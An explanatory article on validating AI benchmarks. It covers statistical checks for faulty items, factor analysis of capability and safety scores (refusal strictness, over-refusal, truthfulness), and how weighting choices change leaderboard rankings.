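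D might also be a sound question that measures something else. Suppose A, B and C are harmful requests, where refusing is scored as correct, and D is a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, where helping is scored as correct. The systems that refuse most readily also refuse D, so the results are again 000011. In this case D belongs in the suite, because without it a system that refused everything would get full marks.

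Both stories produce the same response matrix, so no statistic calculated from it can distinguish them. Finding out which is true requires reading the question, the key and the responses. Deleting item D would be a mistake either way, because the key should be changed in the first story and the item should be kept in the second, perhaps with a separate score.

A real item from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, falls between the two. It is a request, written in mock-Australian slang, for a graphic-novel character who is a South Asian "bird" tech entrepreneur and schemes her way up the corporate ladder. Truong and colleagues found that systems which missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better, and they classed the question as ambiguous. The benchmark's designers may have wanted a low score for a system that understood the request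 and wrote the stereotype. But weaker systems scored better because they misunderstood the question, so their higher scores are not evidence of the safety the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The model behind the check

Truong and colleagues justify their flags with a derivation that starts from the common practice of summarizing a system's performance by its mean score. This practice treats the number of correct answers as a *sufficient statistic* for ability, meaning that once we know how many items a system got right, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about its ability. The derivation combines this assumption with local independence.

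Consider two possible sets of answers from the same system. In one it gets item *j* right and item *k* wrong, in the other it gets *k* right and *j* wrong, and all its other answers are the same. The totals are equal. If the total is sufficient, the ratio of the probabilities of these two patterns must be the same at every level of ability $\theta$, because otherwise the pattern would reveal something about ability that the total does not. Under local independence this gives

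$$\frac{p_j(\theta)}{1-p_j(\theta)}\times\frac{1-p_k(\theta)}{p_k(\theta)}=r_{jk}$$

where $p_j(\theta)$ is the chance of success on item *j* and $r_{jk}$ is a constant. The odds of success on one item are therefore a fixed multiple of the odds on the other, for weak and strong systems alike. On a logarithmic scale, the odds for all the items rise together and stay a fixed distance apart. If the log-odds on one reference item serve as the scale of ability, then

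$$p_j(\theta)=\sigma(\theta-z_j)$$

with $z_j$ as the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model.

The signs of the correlations follow. Under local independence, differences in ability are the only reason for two items' results to move together, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_j(\theta),\,p_k(\theta)\big)\ge 0$$

where $X_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance cannot be negative because both probabilities increase with ability. The tetrachoric correlation always has the same sign as this covariance, so it cannot be negative either. An item's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other items, and so it must be positive. A clearly negative value means that at least one of the assumptions is false for that item.

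The derivation assumes a generative model, which a heuristic suite lacks. A suite's builders may intend the average as a formative measure, whose components can correlate negatively. A negative correlation shows that the average cannot be a complete summary of one ability, which matters to anyone who reads it that way, but it does not show that the question is bad.

The additional assumptions, such as local independence, can fail for ordinary reasons, though Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work calls them "mild". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HELM's automatic grader rejected "15.0" when the answer key was "15". A system that habitually writes decimals will lose marks on many questions for that one reason, so its failures will be correlated even when it is as good at mathematics as other systems.

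The conclusion about signs holds for any model with local independence and a single trait, provided that more of the trait never lowers the chance of success. These models include the Rasch model and models in which some items separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. A reliably negative correlation is therefore evidence against this whole family of models. For the same reason, the absence of negative correlations does not show that the Rasch model fits a benchmark, or that the plain percentage is the best summary of its answers.

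The outcome is less clear when several traits affect the answers. Truong and colleagues consider a model in which each item *j* has a list of loadings $\lambda_j$, one for each trait, and the table $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the traits. To a first approximation, the covariance of two items has the same sign as

$$\lambda_j^{\top}\Sigma\,\lambda_k$$

Suppose one item depends only on a system's readiness to refuse and another only on its readiness to help, each with a loading of 1. If the two traits each have variance 1 and correlate at -0.6 across systems, the expression equals -0.6, so the items will correlate negatively even though both are sound. The expression cannot be negative if the traits correlate positively and no trait makes success less likely on any item. A negative correlation is therefore more suspicious in a mathematics benchmark, where stronger systems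 are probably better at both algebra and geometry, than in a safety suite that rewards both refusing and helping.

### What reviewers found in nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues took their data from HELM, the family of leaderboards that includes HELM Safety. For each benchmark, they ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious to reviewers, who checked them for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors.

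| Benchmark | Systems | Items | Share of items reviewed | Who reviewed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | 5% | Specialist in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | 18% | Same specialist |
| AIR-Bench | 41 | 5,693 | 1% | One of its creators |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | 9% | Native Thai speaker |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | 5% | Two licensed medical professionals |
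| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | 20% | Same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | 19% | Same two professionals |
| OpenBookQA | 91 | 500 | 10% | Checked against public resources |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 79 | 565 | 9% | Checked against public resources |

The share of flagged items with confirmed faults varied between benchmarks, and 84% was the highest. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates the result by giving 84% as the figure across all nine. The benchmarks are also hard to compare, because fifty items are a fifth of the clinical knowledge set but less than a hundredth of AIR-Bench. Reviewers of the smaller sets therefore had to go much further down the list, to items that looked less suspicious.

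Many of the faults are beyond dispute. In one GSM8K problem about raising money for a carnival, the key gives a total of $2,280 instead of $2,180, because it counts $400 for a girl who raised $300. For a question about the price of ice creams, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An MMLU econometrics question refers to a "question 21" that the systems are not given, and some medical questions refer to missing photographs. In ThaiExam, the software that turned scanned exam papers into text apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which removed the correct option from a question about counting nouns.

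Other verdicts depend on judgement. One MMLU question asks for the factors of $36-9x^2$. The reviewer rejected it because three of the four options are algebraically correct, although the keyed answer is the fully factorised one that most teachers would expect. In a ThaiExam question, a doctor is rushing to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The reviewer thought the direct route was morally best and called the question ambiguous. The question may be sound if the exam is supposed to test knowledge of Thai social norms.

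The study would be more convincing with a comparison group. The reviewers checked the flagged questions in order of suspicion, and Truong and colleagues do not report mixing in unflagged ones, which would have shown how often the reviewers find fault with an ordinary question. In a separate exercise, people inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of grading errors. A reviewer who chose GSM8K questions at random would therefore confirm faults in perhaps 30% of them, so the statistics are useful only to the extent that the questions they flag are faulty more often than that.

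The same exercise also tested using OpenAI's o1 model to save reviewers' time. The model read each question, its key and several systems' answers, then proposed a verdict with a short reason for a person to check. Truong and colleagues report 98% precision, which probably means o1 was right about 98 of the 100 questions, since only about 30 were faulty. Unlike the correlations, a model used this way can often distinguish a wrong key from a sound but unusual question, although it may make the same mistakes as the systems under test.

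### Faults that the statistics miss

Truong and colleagues needed a benchmark with known errors to find out how many faults the statistics catch. An earlier team had used language models' answers to flag suspicious GSM8K questions, then inspected them by hand. The team's corrections changed the ranking of systems. They marked 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, although the introduction to *Fantastic Bugs* gives a figure of about 5%.

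Truong and colleagues ranked all 997 questions by item-total correlation, by scalability and by tetrachoric correlation, and counted how many of the 88 faulty ones turned up as they moved down each list. All three statistics did much better than two simpler methods, based on the variance of the answers and on overall agreement between systems. They found many faults near the top of the lists, but the rate dropped sharply further down. No single statistic found all 88, and the three flagged different questions. Reviewing only the questions that all three flag finds faults at a higher rate at first, but reviewing every question that any of them flags eventually finds more.

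The list of 88 is incomplete. It leaves out grading errors, and the specialist who reviewed the flagged questions found 16 faults that the earlier team had missed. Some apparent false alarms in this test were therefore probably real faults, and the true number of missed faults is unknown.

In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues also simulated 100 systems answering 200 questions. They gave each question a random slope between -1 and 1, so that about half the questions favoured weaker systems. Tetrachoric correlation, scalability and alpha did no better than chance at finding those questions, but a fitted item response model with a separate slope for each question did well.

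The failure occurs because scores rise with ability on half the questions and fall on the other half. The total therefore no longer tracks ability, and disagreement with it no longer identifies a faulty question. The success is harder to explain, because the answers alone cannot show which half is faulty. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The fitting procedure must have favoured the right direction for some other reason, or by luck. Real benchmarks are rarely this bad, but the simulation shows that all these methods need most of the questions to be sound. A fault that affects many questions in the same way, such as the grader marking down decimals, can be mistaken for part of the trait.

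Some faults don't show up in the correlations. If every system correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, the matrix shows a column of zeros, which has no correlation with anything because it never varies. The analyst has to notice the pass rate of zero instead. Contamination can also hide a wrong key. If the strongest systems have memorised the published answers, they may reproduce the error and make the faulty question look excellent.

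### How many systems the check needs

A school test may have thousands of candidates, but AI benchmarks often have results for fewer than 100 systems. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16 with 40 unrelated systems and 0.11 with 80. Many sound items that correlate only weakly with the rest of the benchmark will therefore show a negative correlation by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because many AI systems share training data and designs.

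Truong and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K with smaller sets of systems, adding systems in ten different random orders. As the number of systems grew, the share of confirmed faults among the top 50 questions rose and varied less. The share also rose when they drew systems from more of the 18 organisations in the data, and when they included larger and more recent systems. They recommend using 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations, including large systems, and adding new ones every quarter.

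This is sensible advice, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of more organisations from the effect of more systems, because each added organisation brought all its systems with it. The figures of 60 to 80 systems and ten organisations come from one mathematics benchmark and may not suit others. For AIR-Bench and ThaiExam, the study itself used only about 40 systems each.

Newer kinds of evaluation may not reach these numbers. Truong and Koyejo list response matrices with 48 systems for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 14 for WebArena, which tests whether AI agents can use websites. The matrix for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, has 134 rows, but each row is a combination of a language model and the software that lets it use tools. The same model can appear in many rows, so there may be far fewer than 134 independent systems.

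The matrix can also have gaps. For LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, it covers 72 systems and 1,055 problems, but about 11% of the cells are empty because older systems took only the first 713 or 880 problems. Statistics for the newest problems therefore come only from the newer systems. Those systems probably differ less in ability than the full set, which weakens correlations and makes faults harder to detect.

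### The case for publishing item-level results

These checks are impossible with a leaderboard that publishes only totals. Truong and colleagues could study nine benchmarks, most of which they had not built, because HELM releases each system's result on each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on item-level benchmark data, that such releases should be normal practice throughout AI evaluation.

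Average accuracy on MMLU keeps rising, but the averages alone cannot show whether systems have become more capable, the questions have become too easy, or the answers have leaked into training data. Each explanation can affect the results on individual questions differently. Educational test makers already examine results question by question. They try out new questions on a representative sample, check the statistics for each, and drop or rewrite some before anyone's score depends on them. When they reuse questions, they watch for sudden changes in these statistics, which may indicate a leak.

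Item-level data also let outsiders check a benchmark's advertised improvements. MMLU-Pro was advertised as harder and less noisy than MMLU, thanks to extra answer options and expert review. With results for 72 systems on 1,000 of its questions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect such data from many benchmarks. Stanford's AIMS Lab already offers results for 180 systems on 21,905 items in its *Fantastic Bugs* dataset.

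Interpreting the statistics takes more than the table of ones and zeros used to calculate them. The table doesn't show, for example, that the grader had rejected "$7.00". Jiang and colleagues therefore want releases to include the test conditions, the questions and the systems' responses as well as the scores.

If a builder releases a suite's questions and responses in full, the questions can end up in training data, and responses to a safety suite may contain the dangerous information that the suite was testing for. A builder worried about this could publish the response matrix with numbered columns and keep the text private. Outsiders could then identify suspicious items, but they would depend on the builder to read those items and report honestly what was wrong.

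The builder also has to be willing to act on the findings. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of *Fantastic Bugs*, told Stanford HAI that most benchmark developers agreed measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continual maintenance.

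## Evidence from correlations between tasks: what the scores have in common

A suite made up entirely of sound questions can still measure the wrong trait, or several traits at once. Analysts look for this by comparing many AI systems' scores on whole tasks to see which tasks' scores rise and fall together.

Tasks that supposedly measure the same trait should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with tasks that measure something else (*discriminant validity*). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A system that does unusually well on one should do unusually well on the other. But if MATH correlates with FrontierMath no more strongly than with a history quiz, the scores are evidence only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

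Convergent and discriminant validity can fail at once. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests assembled from existing benchmarks. Two of the tests were selections of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. They correlated with each other at only 0.35, while one of them correlated at 0.68 with a test of health knowledge. Noise in short tests lowers correlations, but this explains only part of the result. Correcting for noise, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, gives estimated correlations of 0.44 between the two mathematics tests and 0.80 between mathematics and health knowledge. The models averaged 33% and 31% on the mathematics tests, where guessing would give 25%, so habits such as favouring a particular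 answer letter may have affected these scores as much as mathematical ability did.

Tests can also correlate because they share a format. When the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the idea of comparing convergent with discriminant correlations in 1959, they therefore recommended measuring each trait by at least two methods, which few AI suites do.

### From correlations to factors

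Nineteen tasks have 171 correlations between them, too many to interpret one by one. *Factor analysis* summarises them. It takes a table of scores, with one row per system and one column per task, and assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called *factors*, produce the correlations:

$$x=Lf+e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one system's scores, $f$ is its level on each factor, $L$ is a table of loadings, and $e$ is the part of each score specific to that task, including error. This is the reflective equation extended to several traits. The analyst estimates the loadings, each system's factor levels, and the share of the variation that each factor explains.

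Suppose three tasks depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. On standardised scores, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from these correlations. The share of each task's variance that the factor explains is the square of the task's loading, which is 81%, 64% and 49% for the three tasks, or 65% on average.

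In *exploratory* factor analysis, the computer estimates every loading, and the analyst names each factor by looking at which tasks load highly on it. Many sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, so the analyst has to choose among them, usually preferring a set in which each task loads on few factors. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which tasks each factor affects and sets the other loadings to zero. The resulting model makes a definite prediction, which can turn out to be wrong.

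*Principal component analysis* starts from the same table of scores and finds the weighted sum of the tasks that varies most between systems, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It has no error term, so it does not separate what the tasks share from what is specific to each. In the example above, the first component accounts for more of the variation than the factor does (76% versus 65%) because it also includes some of each task's own noise. A higher percentage therefore does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

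*Parallel analysis* suggests how many factors to keep. Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variation it captures, measured so that a single task counts as 1. Even a table of random numbers has some eigenvalues above 1, so the analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. The result is only a guide. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that the method picks the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. In their own data it pointed to one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly.

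*Multidimensional item response theory* works on individual answers. It takes the response matrix and gives each system *i* several abilities $\theta_{ik}$ and each item *j* a slope $a_{jk}$ for each ability:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik}-b_j\Big)$$

A large slope means that success on the item depends strongly on that ability, and $b_j$ is again the difficulty. The method can reveal that questions within one benchmark depend on different abilities, which its total score would hide. In the model, the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is doubtful for a word problem that needs both reading and arithmetic.

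### General ability and the size of the model

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to the capabilities of language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used the results of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variation. They named these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factor model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few language models. A second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, gave three similar factors.

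Ilić and Gignac had far more data and found a stronger pattern. All their tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a single general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. Among people, scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability". It correlated at 0.54 with a language model's number of *parameters*, the adjustable values that are the usual measure of its size. In the earlier study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of that number.

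Both correlations fit Kearns's argument that general factors largely reflect model size. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor analysis that leaves out size will probably find a factor that reflects size. He tested this on 4,395 language models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These are difficult problems that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

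The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and a puzzle about who is lying. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking things up in a list. Kearns then predicted each subtask's scores from the number of parameters and correlated the residuals, and the average fell to 0.48.

Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but three-quarters of the average correlation remains. This remainder could reflect differences in training data rather than general ability, because two language models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. It could also reflect a shared method in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because all 19 subtasks were multiple-choice.

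Kearns compared three statistical models of the capabilities behind the scores. A *latent factor model* is ordinary factor analysis and doesn't use the size of the AI models. An *observational scaling law* treats the principal components of the scores as capabilities and uses them to predict results on other tasks. His own *structured capabilities model* lets size influence the factors and the factors influence the scores, with a separate error for each task.

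The structured model, which includes size (the number of parameters), fit the data worse on one measure and better on another. On scores that he had rescaled to allow for an S-shaped relationship with size, its comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, was 0.978, against 0.984 for the model without size. Its Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity and is better when lower, was 218,743, against 222,038. The lower value is unsurprising, since size predicts the scores. He could not compare the fit of principal component analysis, because it involves no testable claim about the data.

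He instead compared the structured model with the alternatives by how well they predicted unseen scores. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated each system's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of the hidden subtask's scores to learn how they related to those capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

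The gap between the first two figures is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask on the timing of events. Principal components did better on 7 of the 19 subtasks. More convincingly, both methods did better than size alone on every subtask, so a system's scores on some tasks contain information about its performance on others that its size does not.

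Kearns also concludes that adding size shows the general factor to be an illusion. Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But a model fitted to the rescaled scores without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still lie behind them. Kearns's results show that size and the general factor are closely linked, but not that the factor is only size. That link is a good reason to report size alongside any such factor.

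### What safety benchmarks have in common

The best-known failure of discriminant validity in AI evaluation concerns safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed results from dozens of language models and found that many of these benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. The paper proposed that safety research should pursue goals that are empirically separable from general progress.

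*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, examined the question at the level of individual prompts. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten came from a safety suite. Without using these labels, the method recovered two main dimensions that matched this division, and it did so each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

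Some benchmarks did not group as expected. BBQ tests whether systems rely on social stereotypes, but scores on it tracked general reasoning much more than safety. One of its questions, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires the system to keep track of who did what. Burnell and colleagues had already found that BBQ loaded almost entirely on their reasoning factor. The two studies used different methods and different generations of language models, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

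Scores on WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also tracked reasoning more than safety. Stronger reasoners tended to score lower, because WMDP counts refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer as success. A system can therefore score well simply because it doesn't know the answer, even if it isn't careful.

Ai2 cautions that these results do not necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, since a single score can combine several signals. BBQ, for example, counts stereotyped answers whether they come from prejudice or from confusion about the question. The difference may not matter to someone harmed by such an answer, but it does matter to a developer trying to fix the problem and to anyone who reads a rising average as evidence of better values.

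The dimensions such an analysis finds also depend on which benchmarks it includes. A mixture of reasoning and safety tests will tend to divide into reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis on the same mixture shows that the fitting is stable, but other benchmarks might produce other dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks, with no reasoning tests, and found that safety itself divided into more than one dimension. The study tested 192 language models, of which 134 had complete enough results for factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three together explained 77%.

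The first factor was labelled refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, which is good convergent evidence. Both correlated at about -0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives systems higher scores for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. An average over all eight benchmarks therefore counts refusal several times and combines scores that partly cancel out. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to the second factor, truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01), but correlated at 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

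The factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske described. Language models judged the answers to all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Both benchmarks in the contextual harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were scored by searching the answers for particular strings of text. The two in the truthfulness group, Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, used other automatic scorers. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, yet its results grouped with those of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help to settle whether scoring methods explain the grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs", and one version of parallel analysis supported only two factors.

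Even a single safety benchmark can measure several dimensions. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 language models on HarmBench. They compared statistical models with one tendency to a confirmatory model with three, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each statistical model predicted them. The best single-tendency model gave the true results a typical probability of 72%, and the three-tendency model gave them 77%.

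Most of this difference comes from the copyright questions. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on contextual requests, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing song lyrics depends mainly on what a system has memorised, and Ai2 also found that the copyright questions had much less to do with safety than the rest of HarmBench. Without them, separating the other two kinds of request raised the typical probability only from 75% to 76%. This improvement is probably real, since it appeared in all five random divisions of the data. For many purposes, though, a single refusal score that excludes the copyright questions would be a reasonable summary.

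When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems on one overall score, 13 of the 398 questions still favoured one developer or the other, but only one did after matching on each of the three abilities. The original 13 may have appeared because the overall score mixed abilities, although matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers.

Correlations don't help when systems hardly differ. On three of HELM Safety's other sets of harmful prompts, almost every system passed almost every item, and average pass rates were 92% to 94%. Those systems may share a strong tendency to refuse, but factor analysis can detect only traits that vary across the sampled systems.

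### Common factors without a common cause

A general factor can appear in the scores even if no single thing inside the systems makes them better at every task. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he concluded that people have a general ability that helps them with every task. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the same correlations can arise without any general ability.

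Suppose AI systems have four skills that vary independently, so that being good at one doesn't predict being good at the others. Suppose also that each of four tasks draws equally on three of the skills.

| Task | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Factual recall | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Any two tasks share two of their three skills. If the skills vary equally and a task's score is the sum of its three skills, every pair of tasks correlates at 2/3. In factor analysis, one factor fits this pattern perfectly, with a loading of 0.82 on every task, and explains 67% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81 that explained 65.6%. Their results therefore look much like those from an artificial world with no general ability.

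The factor is still useful in this artificial world because it ranks systems by the total of their four skills and would predict their scores on a new task that used the same skills. But a change that raises the factor need not raise every score. If a developer improves only a system's arithmetic, its scores on A, B and D will rise, but its score on C will not. If one general ability caused all the scores, improving it would raise all four. Correlations across finished systems cannot distinguish these cases, but an experiment that trains one skill could.

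Skills may also reinforce one another, a possibility that Truong and Koyejo raise for test items. The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues developed this idea for human abilities in 2006, under the name *mutualism*. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. Suppose a system would reach levels $K_1$ and $K_2$ on two skills if it learned each alone, but each skill also gains 0.3 times the level of the other:

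$$x_1=K_1+0.3\,x_2, \qquad x_2=K_2+0.3\,x_1$$

Even if $K_1$ and $K_2$ are independent and vary equally across systems, the final levels $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate at 0.55. Learning to program might similarly help a language model solve logic puzzles, and learning to solve logic puzzles might help it program. Testing a system repeatedly during training could show whether gains in one skill come before gains in another, which final scores cannot show.

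Scores may also share a cause other than the trait the suite is supposed to measure, most obviously system size, but also the developer's budget. A developer with more money can pay for more computation, cleaner data and more specialists, which may raise its systems' scores on all the tasks together. Calling the resulting factor "reasoning" would not be evidence that the suite measures reasoning.

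### Related models counted as separate cases

Factor analysis normally assumes that each row of the table is an independent case, so related systems weaken its evidence, just as they weaken the evidence about single items. The problem can be severe on public leaderboards, where anyone can slightly modify a freely available model and upload it under a new name.

Suppose 100 language models belong to two families of 50. One family averages 70 points on each of two tasks, and the other averages 50 on each. Within each family, the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. Across all 100 models, the tasks correlate at 0.8. This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it looks, because it comes entirely from a single difference between two families.

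To remove near-copies from their sample of 3,862 models, Ilić and Gignac first excluded groups with nearly identical scores, along with models that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. They then removed models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. The results were much the same at each stage, so near-copies were probably not responsible for their general factor. But names are a crude guide to ancestry, because two models with quite different names may be versions of the same original.

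Kearns used all 4,395 models that had complete results, and reports that every correlation between his subtasks was statistically significant, including the lowest, 0.11. If those models were independent cases, the standard error would be about 0.015, and a correlation of 0.11 would be far too large to attribute to chance. But the leaderboard covers only 64 distinct architectures. With only 64 independent cases, the standard error would be about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.11 could easily be chance. The true number of independent cases is unknown, so claims about weak correlations or small factors deserve much less confidence than a sample of 4,395 would normally justify.

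Related systems can also make predictions look better than they are. Stewart and colleagues hid individual answers at random, so their statistical models had usually seen other answers from the same system and from closely related ones. Extra dimensions could improve the predictions partly by capturing patterns shared within a family of systems. Hiding all of one developer's systems at a time would be a harder test, and closer to evaluating an unfamiliar system.

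### Whether human abilities and traits carry over

Many builders name their tasks after human abilities, and psychologists have spent a century studying how those abilities relate to one another. Ilić and Gignac tested whether the same relationships hold for AI. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of human intelligence, which places a set of broad abilities beneath a general one. They assigned their 12 tests to four of the broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The confirmatory model failed because it gave two of the four abilities a negative amount of leftover variation, which is impossible.

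They then explored the data and settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor that combined reading with subject knowledge. This model fitted acceptably after they allowed for extra links between three pairs of similar tests. But a model adjusted to fit one set of data needs to be checked on another, as Cronbach and Meehl required of any revised theory.

The failure could mean that the human structure does not apply to AI, but it could also mean that the tests were mislabelled or unsuitable for checking it. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, in which a system chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 with scores on an elementary mathematics test that they also classed as fluid reasoning, but at 0.95 with scores on Winogrande, which they classed as reading. Experts also disagreed about which ability HellaSwag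 tests, since the cognitive scientist who labelled tasks for Burnell and colleagues put it under knowledge.

Personality tests raise the same difficulty more sharply. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person's score has a meaning because researchers studied how people answer. A language model's score can have the same meaning only under *measurement invariance*, where each question relates to the trait in the same way for models as for people.

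A language model can get an average score similar to a human's without answering as a human would. On one well-known questionnaire, people's average scores for the five main personality traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. The questionnaire pairs opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring for one of them. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore averages 3, whichever answer it gives. If it strongly agrees with both statements, for example, it scores 5 and 1. That average is close to the human one for several traits, but hardly any sincere person would answer this way, and a factor analysis of the individual answers would reveal the difference. Sühr and colleagues argue that even matching patterns would not be enough, because the human questionnaire predicts what people do in situations that language models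 may never be in.

The structure of AI abilities may also depend on how developers train their systems. Among the 29 language models from 2020 to 2023 that Burnell and colleagues analyzed, those with *instruction tuning* (extra training to follow requests) tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at plain next-word prediction (correlation -0.50). If a popular training method can improve one ability and weaken another, a new method could change which task scores correlate, so analysts should re-estimate the factors with newer systems before using them to interpret a current suite.

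## Evidence from re-scoring: weights, scales and the set of models

To turn task scores into a total, a suite's builders put them on a common scale, choose weights and an averaging rule, decide how to handle missing results, and decide which tasks and systems to include. Any of these choices can change which system comes first, and the builders of a heuristic suite rarely have a theory that favours one option. But anyone with the task scores can do a *sensitivity check* without new test runs, by redoing the calculation with a different choice and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

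Statisticians developed these checks for *composite indicators*, which combine many measurements of a country or university into one score. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre.

### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose system X scores 90, 50 and 40 in three domains, and system Y scores 60, 60 and 70. With equal weights Y leads by 63.3 to 60. Now give the first domain a weight of $w$ and let the other two share the rest equally. X's lead over Y is

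$$30w-10\cdot\frac{1-w}{2}-30\cdot\frac{1-w}{2}=50w-20$$

so X leads once $w$ passes 0.40. Equal weighting sets $w$ at 0.33, so someone who thinks the first domain matters only a little more than the others will reach the opposite conclusion. If every possible combination of three weights is equally likely, X leads in 37.5% of them.

The other choices matter too. Each row below makes one change to the original calculation, except the fifth, which builds on the fourth.

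| Change | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| First domain counts for half | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Rescale each domain from worst system (0) to best (100) | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Rescale after a very weak system joins | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| X's third result is missing and left out | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| X's third result is missing and counted as 0 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Drop the third domain for both | 70.0 | 60.0 |

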